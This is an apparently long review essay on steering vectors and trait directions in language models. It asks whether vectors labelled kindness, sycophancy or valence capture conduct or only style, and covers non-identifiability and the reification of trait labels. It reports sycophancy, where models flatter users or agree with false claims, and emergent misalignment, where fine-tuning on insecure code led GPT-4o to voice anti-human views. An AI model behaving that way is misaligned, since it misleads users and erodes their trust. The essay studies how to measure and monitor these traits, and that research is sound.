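If removing a direction changes a model's behavior, that suggests the model was using the direction. Finding no change is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the model may recover the same information from other layers or tokens. Neither result shows what the direction represents, since a model could use a direction for warmth to determine how much to give.

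### Measuring a choice

The clearest outcome is still a choice that tone can't alter. This test comes late because it needs a suitable task for each trait.

A test has to check whether a vector changes the model's choices, not just its preferences. Luo and colleagues found that their sycophancy vector still shifted Qwen3-14B's preferences on a new set of questions but didn't reliably improve accuracy in any case they tested. Three human raters then read the models' free-form answers and found better correction of users' factual errors in a DeepSeek model but not in Qwen. The preference scores and the written answers therefore supported different conclusions. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the raters to settle the matter.

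A vector that changes the model's choices could still be pushing it toward large numbers or a particular option, so the crossed design and the change of encoding are useful here too.

### Comparing two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix shows how much of a score comes from the trait and how much from the way of measuring it. Suppose researchers give a model 100 system prompts and measure its kindness and honesty under each. An LLM judge scores both traits from the model's answers. The researchers also record two of the model's choices, how much money to give away and whether to admit a mistake that loses it points.

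The correlations in this table are invented. The diagonal shows how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself.

| | Kindness, judge | Honesty, judge | Kindness, choice | Honesty, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness, judge | 0.90 | | | |
| Honesty, judge | 0.70 | 0.88 | | |
| Kindness, choice | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Honesty, choice | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The judge's kindness scores correlate at 0.70 with its honesty scores but only at 0.30 with the size of the gifts. Both sets of scores probably reflect something else the judge rewards, such as warm and fluent prose. Correcting for the unreliability of the two measures raises the 0.30 correlation only to 0.35, so noise doesn't explain why it is low.

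The correlations for the same trait measured in two ways (0.30 and 0.25) are still a little higher than those between different traits measured in different ways (0.20 and 0.15). This suggests that the judge's scores partly reflect kindness and honesty, although a general impression influences them much more.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists the formal criteria. Two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, whether or not the measures of different traits share a measurement method. The invented scores meet this requirement when the different traits are measured by different methods, but not when they are measured by the same one.

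To test a trait direction, researchers can add the projection of the model's activations onto it as a third method. The projection on the kindness vector should correlate more strongly with the gifts than with the judge's honesty scores or the projection on an honesty vector. If it correlates strongly with the judge's kindness scores but barely with the gifts, the vector has captured whatever the judge scores as kindness.

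This works only if the methods are very different. Contreras built such a matrix from the new questionnaire for language models and a standard Big Five questionnaire, but both rely on self-report, so their methods are similar. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities do.

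### A test of valence in a maze

Li and colleagues used several of these tests in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* to study a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. Valence isn't a character trait, but it raises the same problem of what the direction represents.

The model moved through a text maze for fifteen turns. One kind of tile added 15 points to its score, and another subtracted 15. At some point, an unavoidable wind carried the model to one of these tiles. In half of the runs, a message three turns earlier had announced which kind it would be. The researchers subtracted the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones. They did this in four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and in a copy of the smallest Qwen model further trained on mazes.

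One test changed the encoding by reporting the wind's effect on the score either as a number, such as +15, or as a sentence. A direction built from runs with numbers was then read on runs with sentences. Its score was the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome has a higher projection than a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for a useless direction. In Qwen3-4B, the score was 0.670 on numbers and 0.648 on sentences, so the direction kept 87% of its advantage over chance (0.148 of 0.170). Every model kept at least that share. Directions built from sentences and read on numbers often kept less, with a low of 37% in Gemma-3-4B.

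The researchers varied the history by including or omitting an earlier announcement, but gave the model the same final report of its score. A direction built from runs with an announcement kept only 24% to 55% of its signal in runs without one, even though the model had just read the same outcome in both.

The researchers then edited the transcripts to find the reason. Replacing the earlier announcement with its opposite slightly reversed the gap between good and bad outcomes. Replacing the later report of where the wind had carried the model reduced the gap by only 18%. In the runs with an announcement, the direction mostly reflected what the model had read in advance.

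An announcement normally shifts the model's activations along the direction. Steering Qwen3-4B by the same amount in runs without an announcement changed 3.8% of its moves, while none of eight random directions changed more than 1%. Steering by six times that amount changed about 50% of the moves, compared with 3% to 4% for random directions.

Removing the direction only reduced how often the model made different moves after a good announcement than after a bad one from 31.3% to 30.3% of turns before the wind arrived. The model could respond to the direction, but its usual reaction to an announcement didn't depend much on it at the layer tested. The researchers removed the direction at only one token per turn and at no more than three layers, so the model may have used the same information from elsewhere.

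A model's natural dependence on a direction can change with training. After the extra training on mazes, removing the direction at three layers weakened the announcements' effect by 19%, compared with 2% before. The direction also became much better at predicting the model's future score. It still depended on the history, keeping only 40% of its signal in runs without an announcement, up from 24%. These changes come from a single training run, so another run might give different figures.

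Passing a test with reworded answers isn't enough to show that a kindness monitor detects more than style. Researchers should also keep the final answer fixed and change the earlier conversation, for example by having the user ask for gentle advice in one version and blunt advice in the other.

### Six occupations in two models

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in Llama, where stable vectors barely steered the model. The model answered the same 90 questions in each of six occupational roles, including 15 questions from that occupation's own field. For each question, they subtracted the activation for the model's default answer from the activation for its answer in the role.

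For each occupation, they also built one vector from questions inside its field and another from questions outside it. In Qwen, the two vectors for the same occupation had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.37 for different occupations. In Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. The vectors therefore captured something about an occupation that remained when, for instance, the lawyer answered questions unrelated to law.

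At the usual level of randomness, steering raised the share of Qwen's answers that were fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random direction had no clear effect. The increase was specific to the intended occupation, whose score rose by 24.7 percentage points more than the average for the other five. A judge guessing the occupation was right 36.9% of the time, up from roughly chance (17.0%).

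In Llama, the small gain from steering appeared only when the researchers turned off random sampling. To check whether their method was at fault, they built a vector for answering in French. It produced clean French in up to 76.7% of Qwen's answers, but no steering strength produced coherent French in Llama, so the problem wasn't specific to occupations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues had steered the same Llama model using vectors built with prompts on both sides of the contrast, so subtracting default answers may have contributed to the failure.

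Even the good results in Qwen don't separate a lawyer's way of thinking from a lawyer's way of writing. The controls show that the vector did more than change the style generally, but each occupation has its own vocabulary and manner, and a judge scored only the text. Testing whether the vector changed decisions would require a choice on which the occupations differ, such as whether to sign a contract with a risky clause.

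### Taking a vector apart

Testing for known styles can't reveal the ones that nobody thought of. Researchers can look for those with sparse autoencoders, the small networks that Zhang and colleagues used to study altruism. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features, each with its own direction, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of the directions of the few features that are active.

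Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, applied such networks to differences between activations, the same material that goes into a difference in means. They matched each token's activation from one dataset with the most similar activation from the other dataset, subtracted one from the other, and trained the network to represent the differences with 16 features. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with each feature and had an LLM describe how the answers changed.

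A vector for medical text in Qwen split into parts for cell biology, treatments, research findings and disease. A vector for unsafe answers contained parts about hacking and manipulative relationships, but also one that made the model call a request illegal or unethical, so the label "unsafe" covered behaviours that work against each other.

The parts of a vector had more consistent effects than the whole vector, as measured by how similar the LLM's descriptions of the changes were across 128 instructions. For the medical vector at the later of two layers in Qwen, the average similarity was 0.329 for the parts and 0.205 for the whole. The parts had a higher average similarity in seven of the eight combinations of model, layer and dataset.

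Some of this improvement came from selecting which parts to keep. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only those that an LLM judged relevant to the dataset and easy to interpret. The same filter also improved randomly chosen difference vectors, though usually by less. They note that it may discard parts that capture tone or style. Measuring how much of a kindness vector is style would require keeping those parts. Neither dataset concerned a character trait, so nobody has shown yet that the method can split kindness into tone and conduct.

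After splitting a vector into parts, researchers need to steer with each one, because a part's size doesn't show how much it affects the model's behavior. A direction shared by all six occupation vectors accounted for 36% to 84% of each vector's squared length. Yet steering Qwen with the shared part raised the proportion of in-role answers by only 4.4 percentage points, while steering with the remainder raised it by 16.9. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a component with 15.4% of a vector's squared length produced 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. Style could likewise be a small part of a kindness vector and cause most of its effect, or be a large part and cause very little.

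### Steering one concept and scoring the others

Researchers usually score only the concept they steered. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead labelled every sentence for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that corresponded to each concept in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

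When the researchers measured only which features went with which concepts, the concepts looked well separated, since most features tracked just one. But steering with a feature also affected other concepts. The researchers divided each feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on all the others. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. The intended effect was still usually larger than any single side effect, because the sum covers at least seven other concepts.

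When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the effects of the two features added together. Two directions can therefore each affect several concepts without interfering with each other. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers can establish independence only by changing one feature and observing the output.

Feng and colleagues held one personality trait's vector at a fixed strength while varying another's, and reported negligible effects on the fixed trait across five layers. That suggests vectors for different traits needn't interfere with each other, but they compared traits only with other traits, not with style. To separate kindness from style, researchers could score each answer steered with a kindness vector for kindness, warmth, length, formality and agreement with the user, and also record a choice the model makes. If warmth rises and the choice stays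 the same, the vector mostly affects style.

### Removing too much

When a style direction overlaps with a trait, removing the style takes some of the trait with it, and the overlap can come from the examples behind the style direction. Suppose a researcher has a perfect kindness vector, (1, 0), where the first number is kindness and the second is warmth. The researcher builds a warmth direction from warm and cold answers, but the warm answers are also kinder, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting it out gives

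(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The resulting vector is 20% shorter and points towards coldness as well as kindness. Steering with it would make the model kind but curt, even though the original vector contained no style. The four groups of answers in the crossed design help to prevent this, because subtracting harsh answers from gentle ones that give the same advice produces a warmth direction with much less kindness in it.

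Other traits overlap because people usually show them together. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warm without being sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also lowered its warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Also adding a warmth vector brought warmth back only to 30.0. After they changed the coordinates to give each trait its own axis, warmth reached 43.0 with sycophancy at 51.5. They think the remaining loss arises partly because the two traits are intrinsically linked.

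It is hard to tell whether such a loss comes from a flaw in the method or from the meaning of the traits. Warmth may include some agreement with a distressed person, so removing all such agreement could leave a model that sounds pleasant but never takes the person's side. Li and colleagues face a similar question about valence. Their results suggest that their direction does not measure only how good an outcome is, but it could still represent a kind of valence that also depends on what the model had reason to expect.

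Before testing, researchers have to decide which changes to the text should alter the projection and which should not. For compassion, they could remove the effects of length and formatting, and report results with and without the effect of warmth. For politeness, the crossed design needs the opposite interpretation, because a politeness vector fails if its projection stays the same when courteous words become rude ones.

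## Does a trait label name one thing inside the model?

A researcher who calls a direction "the sycophancy vector" implies that the model contains one thing that matches the word, and that this thing makes the model flatter people or give in to them. Extracting the vector doesn't show either, because the method returns one vector whatever the examples contain. If we invented a trait that combined politeness with a love of trains, the method would produce a vector for it, and steering with that vector would probably push the model towards both.

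Reification is the mistake of treating a label for a pattern as if it named a real, single thing that causes the pattern. Suppose a model praises a bad poem, and someone says this happened because its sycophancy vector was active. That explains the praise only if we have evidence about the vector besides the praise. Otherwise, it just redescribes the praise in terms of activations.

### Old warnings about names

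Psychologists have names for two versions of this mistake. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Hanfstingl and colleagues (2024) trace the first term to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". The personality psychologist Jack Block complained that the jingle fallacy "suggests agreements that do not exist" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020).

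Both fallacies can occur with trait directions. Two groups can each publish a sycophancy vector, one built from flattery and the other from giving in on factual disagreements, and readers may take the results as evidence about one trait. Conversely, the evil and impolite vectors that moved in parallel during OLMo-3's pretraining might partly capture the same hostile tone under different names.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel challenged the idea that people have broad traits that show across situations. He observed that personality scores rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation, a level that leaves about 91% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Defenders of traits replied that a single action is a noisy measure and people's averages over many occasions are much more predictable. The same reply applies to testing a steered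 model on a single gambling game.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden asked what a trait such as extraversion would have to be for a test to measure it. Researchers infer the trait from test answers, and can treat it as a convenient summary of those answers or as something real that causes them. Borsboom and his colleagues argued that the standard statistical models make sense only if the trait is real, because in those models it causes the answers. They also warned that a variable describing differences between people need not correspond to anything inside one person.

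A difference in means is by construction a summary of how two sets of examples differ. It is a further claim that this summary measures a variable inside the model, and that the variable made the two sets differ.

Drew McDermott gave AI researchers a similar warning in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers were giving their procedures names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which made it easy to believe that the programs understood things and had goals. McDermott suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the procedure understood anything.

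### Separating agreement from praise

Sycophancy is a good test case because people use the word both for flattery and for agreeing with someone who is wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate directions for these two behaviors and a third for agreeing with a user who is right.

In the examples, a user states a claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks the model for the answer. A reply that repeats the claim counts as sycophantic agreement if the claim is false and as genuine agreement if it is true. Some replies also praise the user. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody offered an opinion, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

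In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25, though they partly realigned after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. The early layers apparently represent that the model is agreeing, and the later ones distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. The later layers may partly be distinguishing true statements from false ones in general, because sycophantic agreement is always false in these examples and genuine agreement is always true.

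The researchers then steered with each direction. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
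| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The results for praise are convincing, but those for the two kinds of agreement are weaker than they look. Without steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. A single vector for agreeing with anything would have produced the same pattern. Steering towards agreement could only add agreement with false claims, because the model already agreed with all the true ones. Steering away would mainly remove agreement with true claims, because there was almost no agreement with false ones to remove.

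A harder set of questions is more informative because Qwen already agreed with users' misinformation in 49.8% of its answers to them. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. For the genuine direction, the ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem partly separable, though less cleanly than in the arithmetic examples.

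The researchers derived the praise direction from replies with phrases like "That was such an insightful question" and replies without them. They varied the phrasing, but praise is still mostly a matter of how the text sounds, while agreement is a decision about what to assert. The word "sycophancy" therefore covers both a style of writing and a kind of behavior.

This also explains how a single sycophancy vector can steer a model successfully. Suppose the directions for praise and agreement are perpendicular, and the examples contain three times as much praise as agreement. The combined vector has a cosine of 0.95 with praise and 0.32 with agreement. Steering with it raises both, so a judge looking for sycophancy will report that the vector works. Steering against it would mostly remove the compliments and could leave the model agreeing with the user's mistakes.

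### Flat Earth, round Earth

Researchers usually test a vector for reducing sycophancy by checking whether the model agrees less with users' opinions. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) also checked whether the model agreed less with facts. For each of 25 topics, a user stated one position and, in a separate conversation, the opposite one. The topics ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the Earth is flat.

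Asking about both sides helps show whether the model's ordinary answers reflect sycophancy or a consistent preference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, so it had a consistent preference for books. On cats and dogs, it agreed with both positions.

Buchan built the steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation before it agreed from its average activation before it disagreed. The vector reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with correct facts by 14%, although both had started above 90%. The steered model was less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. A test using only false claims would have missed this drop in agreement with facts, because the model agreed with fewer than 6% of false claims before steering.

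The size of the effect on facts is uncertain. Buchan reports a 20% fall in another analysis, and in a test of different steering strengths, agreement with facts ended at 72% and sycophantic agreement at 9%. Percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because the same change in log odds moves a rate near 50% much further than one near 100%. In log odds, steering shifted sycophantic agreement by about 4.9 and factual agreement by about 2.2, so the effect on sycophancy was about twice as large, not six times.

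These results fit a vector for disagreement in general, whose effect depends on how firmly the model holds each answer. How often the model agreed with both sides of a topic predicted how much steering would change its answers, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones. A random direction produced a 7.3-point difference between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 74.6 points for the real vector, so the pattern wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model.

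The sycophancy depended on the prompt. Buchan had told the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and no steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. Steering under the neutral prompt still cut agreement with facts from 100% to 70%. At the same strength, the drop under the casual prompt was only 3%, which is hard to reconcile with the 78% agreement Buchan measured at that strength in the strength test. These tests used ten answers per question, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

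The model's activations did distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The main dimensions of variation for sycophantic and factual agreement overlapped less than those for two random halves of the data. But the steering vector aligned about equally with both sets of dimensions. Buchan concludes that sycophancy may correspond to a real pattern in the model, but that this vector does not isolate it. The evidence comes from one compressed eight-billion-parameter model. In Mistral-7B, steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test.

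### Two contrasts with one name

Vennemeyer and colleagues could change sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement, but Buchan couldn't. The most likely reason is that they built their vectors from different contrasts. Buchan put all agreement on one side, so the vector included whatever sycophantic and factual agreement have in common. Vennemeyer and colleagues put sycophantic and genuine agreement on opposite sides, so much of what the two share cancelled out. Buchan's prompt also asked for a YES or NO, so that vector may partly represent the word "no", as in the logic task where a vector captured an answer label.

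The layer may matter too. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement almost identical in early layers. But Buchan's vector had almost no effect at layer 24, so steering later wouldn't have solved the problem.

A paper could reasonably call either vector "the sycophancy direction". A company that used the first to make its assistant less sycophantic would also make it less willing to confirm that vaccines don't cause autism.

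### The number of traits depends on the list

If trait labels named separate things inside a model, we might expect their vectors to point in separate directions. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three lists of traits in three families of models using effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors uses. Five perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of five, or 100% of the maximum. If two of the five were identical, the effective rank would be lower.

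Vectors for two lists from personality testing, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types, had effective ranks of 97% to 99% of the maximum, compared with 85% for an improvised collection of traits. By one common formula, a pair of vectors with a cosine of c has an effective rank of 1/(1 + c²) as a share of the maximum, so 85% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.42, and 97% to 99% corresponds to cosines of 0.18 to 0.10. In a longer list, smaller overlaps produce the same percentages.

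Psychologists designed the Big Five to be largely independent, so the vectors may reproduce that design. A high effective rank also doesn't show that a list matches the model's real traits, since random vectors would have a high effective rank too. The Big Five and Myers-Briggs both include extraversion, and each list's vectors can be nearly perpendicular even if the two lists describe many of the same traits under different names.

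Removing the overlap between trait vectors made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. The study used the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which goes through the vectors in order and subtracts from each one whatever it shares with those before it. If warmth and agreeableness overlap, whichever comes first keeps the shared part. So even when trait vectors are perpendicular, how two traits are separated can depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

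### Why steering can't single out one vector

Even if researchers choose the contrast perfectly and the vector steers the model as intended, it isn't the only vector that would do so. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*.

Let h be the activation at the steered layer and o the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. For a small push αv, the change in the scores is approximately proportional to the push:

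o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J, the Jacobian, is a table of numbers showing how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes. Now suppose that some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ does exactly what steering with v does. The vectors that have no effect make up the null space of J. Since any multiple of v₀ is also in the null space, there are infinitely many vectors with the same effect as v.

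For example, if an activation has three numbers and the scores depend only on the first two, the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) will steer the model identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.38. But as monitors, they can give very different readings of how much of the trait is present. The activation (0, 0, 10) has a projection of 0 on the first vector and 9.2 on the second.

### Does the proof apply to real models?

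The proof assumes that J has a null space, which isn't guaranteed. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation and many more possible next tokens, so every direction could affect at least some scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space indirectly. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and assumed that dimensions along which the activations didn't vary noticeably don't affect the output. The activations varied noticeably along 57 to 63 dimensions in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

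This method would find a huge null space in any large model, because 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions. It also measures how much activations vary along a direction, not how much that direction affects the output. The output could be very sensitive to a direction along which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the two spaces coincide.

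The argument also holds only locally. J differs for every prompt and token, so a vector that leaves the next token's scores unchanged may affect the token after it. To be equivalent to v, v + v₀ would have to match it on every prompt. The approximation error also grows with α², where α is the dose.

Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, which doesn't rely on an approximation. If we multiply every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change, the network computes the same outputs, but the steering vector becomes Av instead of v. This could give two perpendicular vectors a cosine of 0.71, so the network's outputs don't determine the angle between trait vectors. But the change requires new weights, so it doesn't give us a second vector for the original model. Their derivation also uses a simplified layer. Real transformers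 rescale activations between layers according to their length, and most choices of A would change the result of that step.

### What the experiment showed

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the proof on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered with each trait vector, then with the same vector plus a random perpendicular vector of length one, and scored the text with existing classifiers. The average difference in trait scores was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

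An unchanged formality score after adding a perpendicular vector to the trait vector is weak evidence of a null space. If the trait vector has length 10 and the added vector has length 1, their sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the original trait vector, so the addition barely changes it. Even a larger addition might leave the score unchanged while changing other things about the text, because the classifier measures only formality.

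The output did change, as measured by the model's scores for the next token. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the trait vector moved these scores 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as the original steering had in Qwen, and 0.54 to 0.84 times as far in Llama. The vectors therefore don't meet the paper's definition of equivalence, which requires identical outputs.

The researchers instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the trait vector with a random one of the same length. But replacing a vector with a nearly perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that vector does, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73, as expected for a model with no null space. Llama's were 0.47 to 0.68, so it may have some directions that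 matter less than others.

Another test compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. In the linear approximation, vectors pointing in partly opposite directions should tend to have opposite effects. Similar scores from such vectors may mean that neither vector moved the score much.

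The experiment therefore adds little to the proof, but the proof still matters in principle, and better evidence supports the same conclusion. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three evil vectors all made the model more evil, although they pointed in quite different directions. So successful steering shows only that a vector is one way to produce the behaviour.

### What would make the vector unique

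Extra assumptions can narrow the choice. An earlier version of the paper by Venkatesh and Kurapath lists four.

Independent component analysis can recover each trait's direction, though not its length or sign, if the traits vary independently and at most one of them follows a bell curve. Real traits rarely vary independently; formal writing, for example, also tends to be polite.

If the true vector has only a few non-zero numbers, researchers can look for the sparsest vector that produces the observed effect. But there is no particular reason to expect a trait to be sparse in the model's own coordinates. The mathematics also requires J to approximately preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, which researchers would need to check.

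Using examples from several settings can also help. Formality might come with jargon in academic writing, a professional tone in business and precise wording in law. A vector that keeps only what the three have in common would leave out most of these accompanying features. This is the most practical of the four, because researchers can collect such examples deliberately. It narrows the possibilities but doesn't guarantee a single answer, because any accompanying feature that appears in all the settings will remain.

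The last condition, consistency across layers, can't remove the ambiguity in the way Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. They suggest that a component with no effect at one layer will usually become visible at a later one. But the steered layer can affect the output only through the layers after it, so if a push has no effect on the output, the changes it causes in later layers have none either. Comparing vectors from several layers might still reveal noise in the extraction.

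### Is there a real structure behind the labels?

Some philosophers take a more realist view of personas. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model, if any, we should identify as a mind. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise across contexts and interpret as a character. In their view, persona vectors give access to behaviour the model has already learned, and together they form a low-dimensional space. They also suggest that this space has distinct regions where the model tends to settle.

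The argument for gateways starts from emergent misalignment, in which GPT-4o expressed anti-human views after being trained on examples of insecure code. The examples couldn't have taught it those views, so the training must have made something already in the model more active.

The argument for a small space relies on Lu and colleagues' study of 275 roles. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited, because it comes from one study of open models.

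The researchers also ran a small experiment in which Qwen 3 32B read a conversation where it had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They edited the stored activations for its previous replies, moving them towards the default assistant, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a language model. Since the text was the same, something in the activations must have helped sustain the persona. However, the experiment only tested how the model described itself, which can change without its decisions changing.

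This is evidence that persona space has an organised structure, but not that the usual trait labels, such as "sycophancy", name places in it. If between four and nineteen dimensions capture most of the variation among 275 roles, many of the role names share the same few directions, which is the jangle fallacy on a large scale. The dimensions don't have obvious names either. The second ran from roles like "swarm" to roles like "teenager" in Qwen and Llama, but from "chef" to "theorist" in Gemma. The main dimension, which separates roles like "ghost" from roles like "consultant", could partly reflect the difference between theatrical and businesslike prose.

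### Concepts and the tests that reveal them

A different response is that we can't say which concepts a model has without saying how we would test for them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat concepts as "affordances", a term from psychology for what something allows us to do with it. In their example, looking at two iron filings or weighing them won't tell us which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Likewise, if every example that changes a text's sentiment also changes its topic, no analysis of those examples can separate the two.

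In Buchan's experiment, a direction for sycophancy looks the same as a direction for agreeing in general when the claims are all false. True claims are needed to tell the two apart.

A realist can accept all this, because something may exist inside the model that no test has yet detected. But anyone who claims that it does should say which test would reveal it. For Beckmann and Butlin's regions, the test would be whether the model moves abruptly, rather than gradually, between personas when researchers steer it slowly from one to another.

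Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use two criteria for whether part of a model represents a concept. It should activate when the input contains the concept, and changing it should change the concept's role in the output. A direction for agreement in general could meet both criteria for sycophancy, because it would be active whenever the model agreed sycophantically, and steering along it would change how often that happened. So we also need to know that the direction isn't equally active when the model agrees with something true.

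Ronge and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. A second model usually labels each feature after reading text that activates it, so the label describes when the feature is active, not what it does to the output. In their tests, the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

### How to word a claim

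Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models. About half were worded in ways that could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, but such wording is easy to find in work on trait directions.

Their remedy is to match the claim to the kind of evidence. A correlation supports a prediction, and an intervention supports a claim about what that intervention does. Neither shows that the model has a single internal variable for the trait. Applied to an altruism vector, the rule might look like this:

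| What researchers found | What they can say | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Projection rises with a judge's altruism score | Projection on this direction predicts the judge's score for these answers | The direction represents altruism |
| Steering raises gifts more than control directions do | Adding this vector makes the model give more in this game | This is the model's altruism vector |
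| Removing the direction reduces unsteered giving | The model's giving in this game partly depends on this direction | The model gives because it is altruistic |
| The effects persist across wordings, answer formats and games | The direction influences giving across these settings | It is the only direction that does |

Claims in the last column may turn out to be true. The wording still matters because people who use a vector for monitoring or control will rely on its name to decide what it can do.

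McDermott's placeholder name G0034 suggests a simple check, which is whether a claim still follows from the experiment when a code such as "direction 8-A" replaces the trait name. In Buchan's case, "direction 8-A reduces agreement with users' opinions" would still follow, but "direction 8-A makes the model less sycophantic" would lead readers to ask what else it reduces. A name that describes the contrast, such as "disagreement minus agreement, layer 8", would be more useful than a code because readers would know to ask how the direction affects agreement that the Earth is round.
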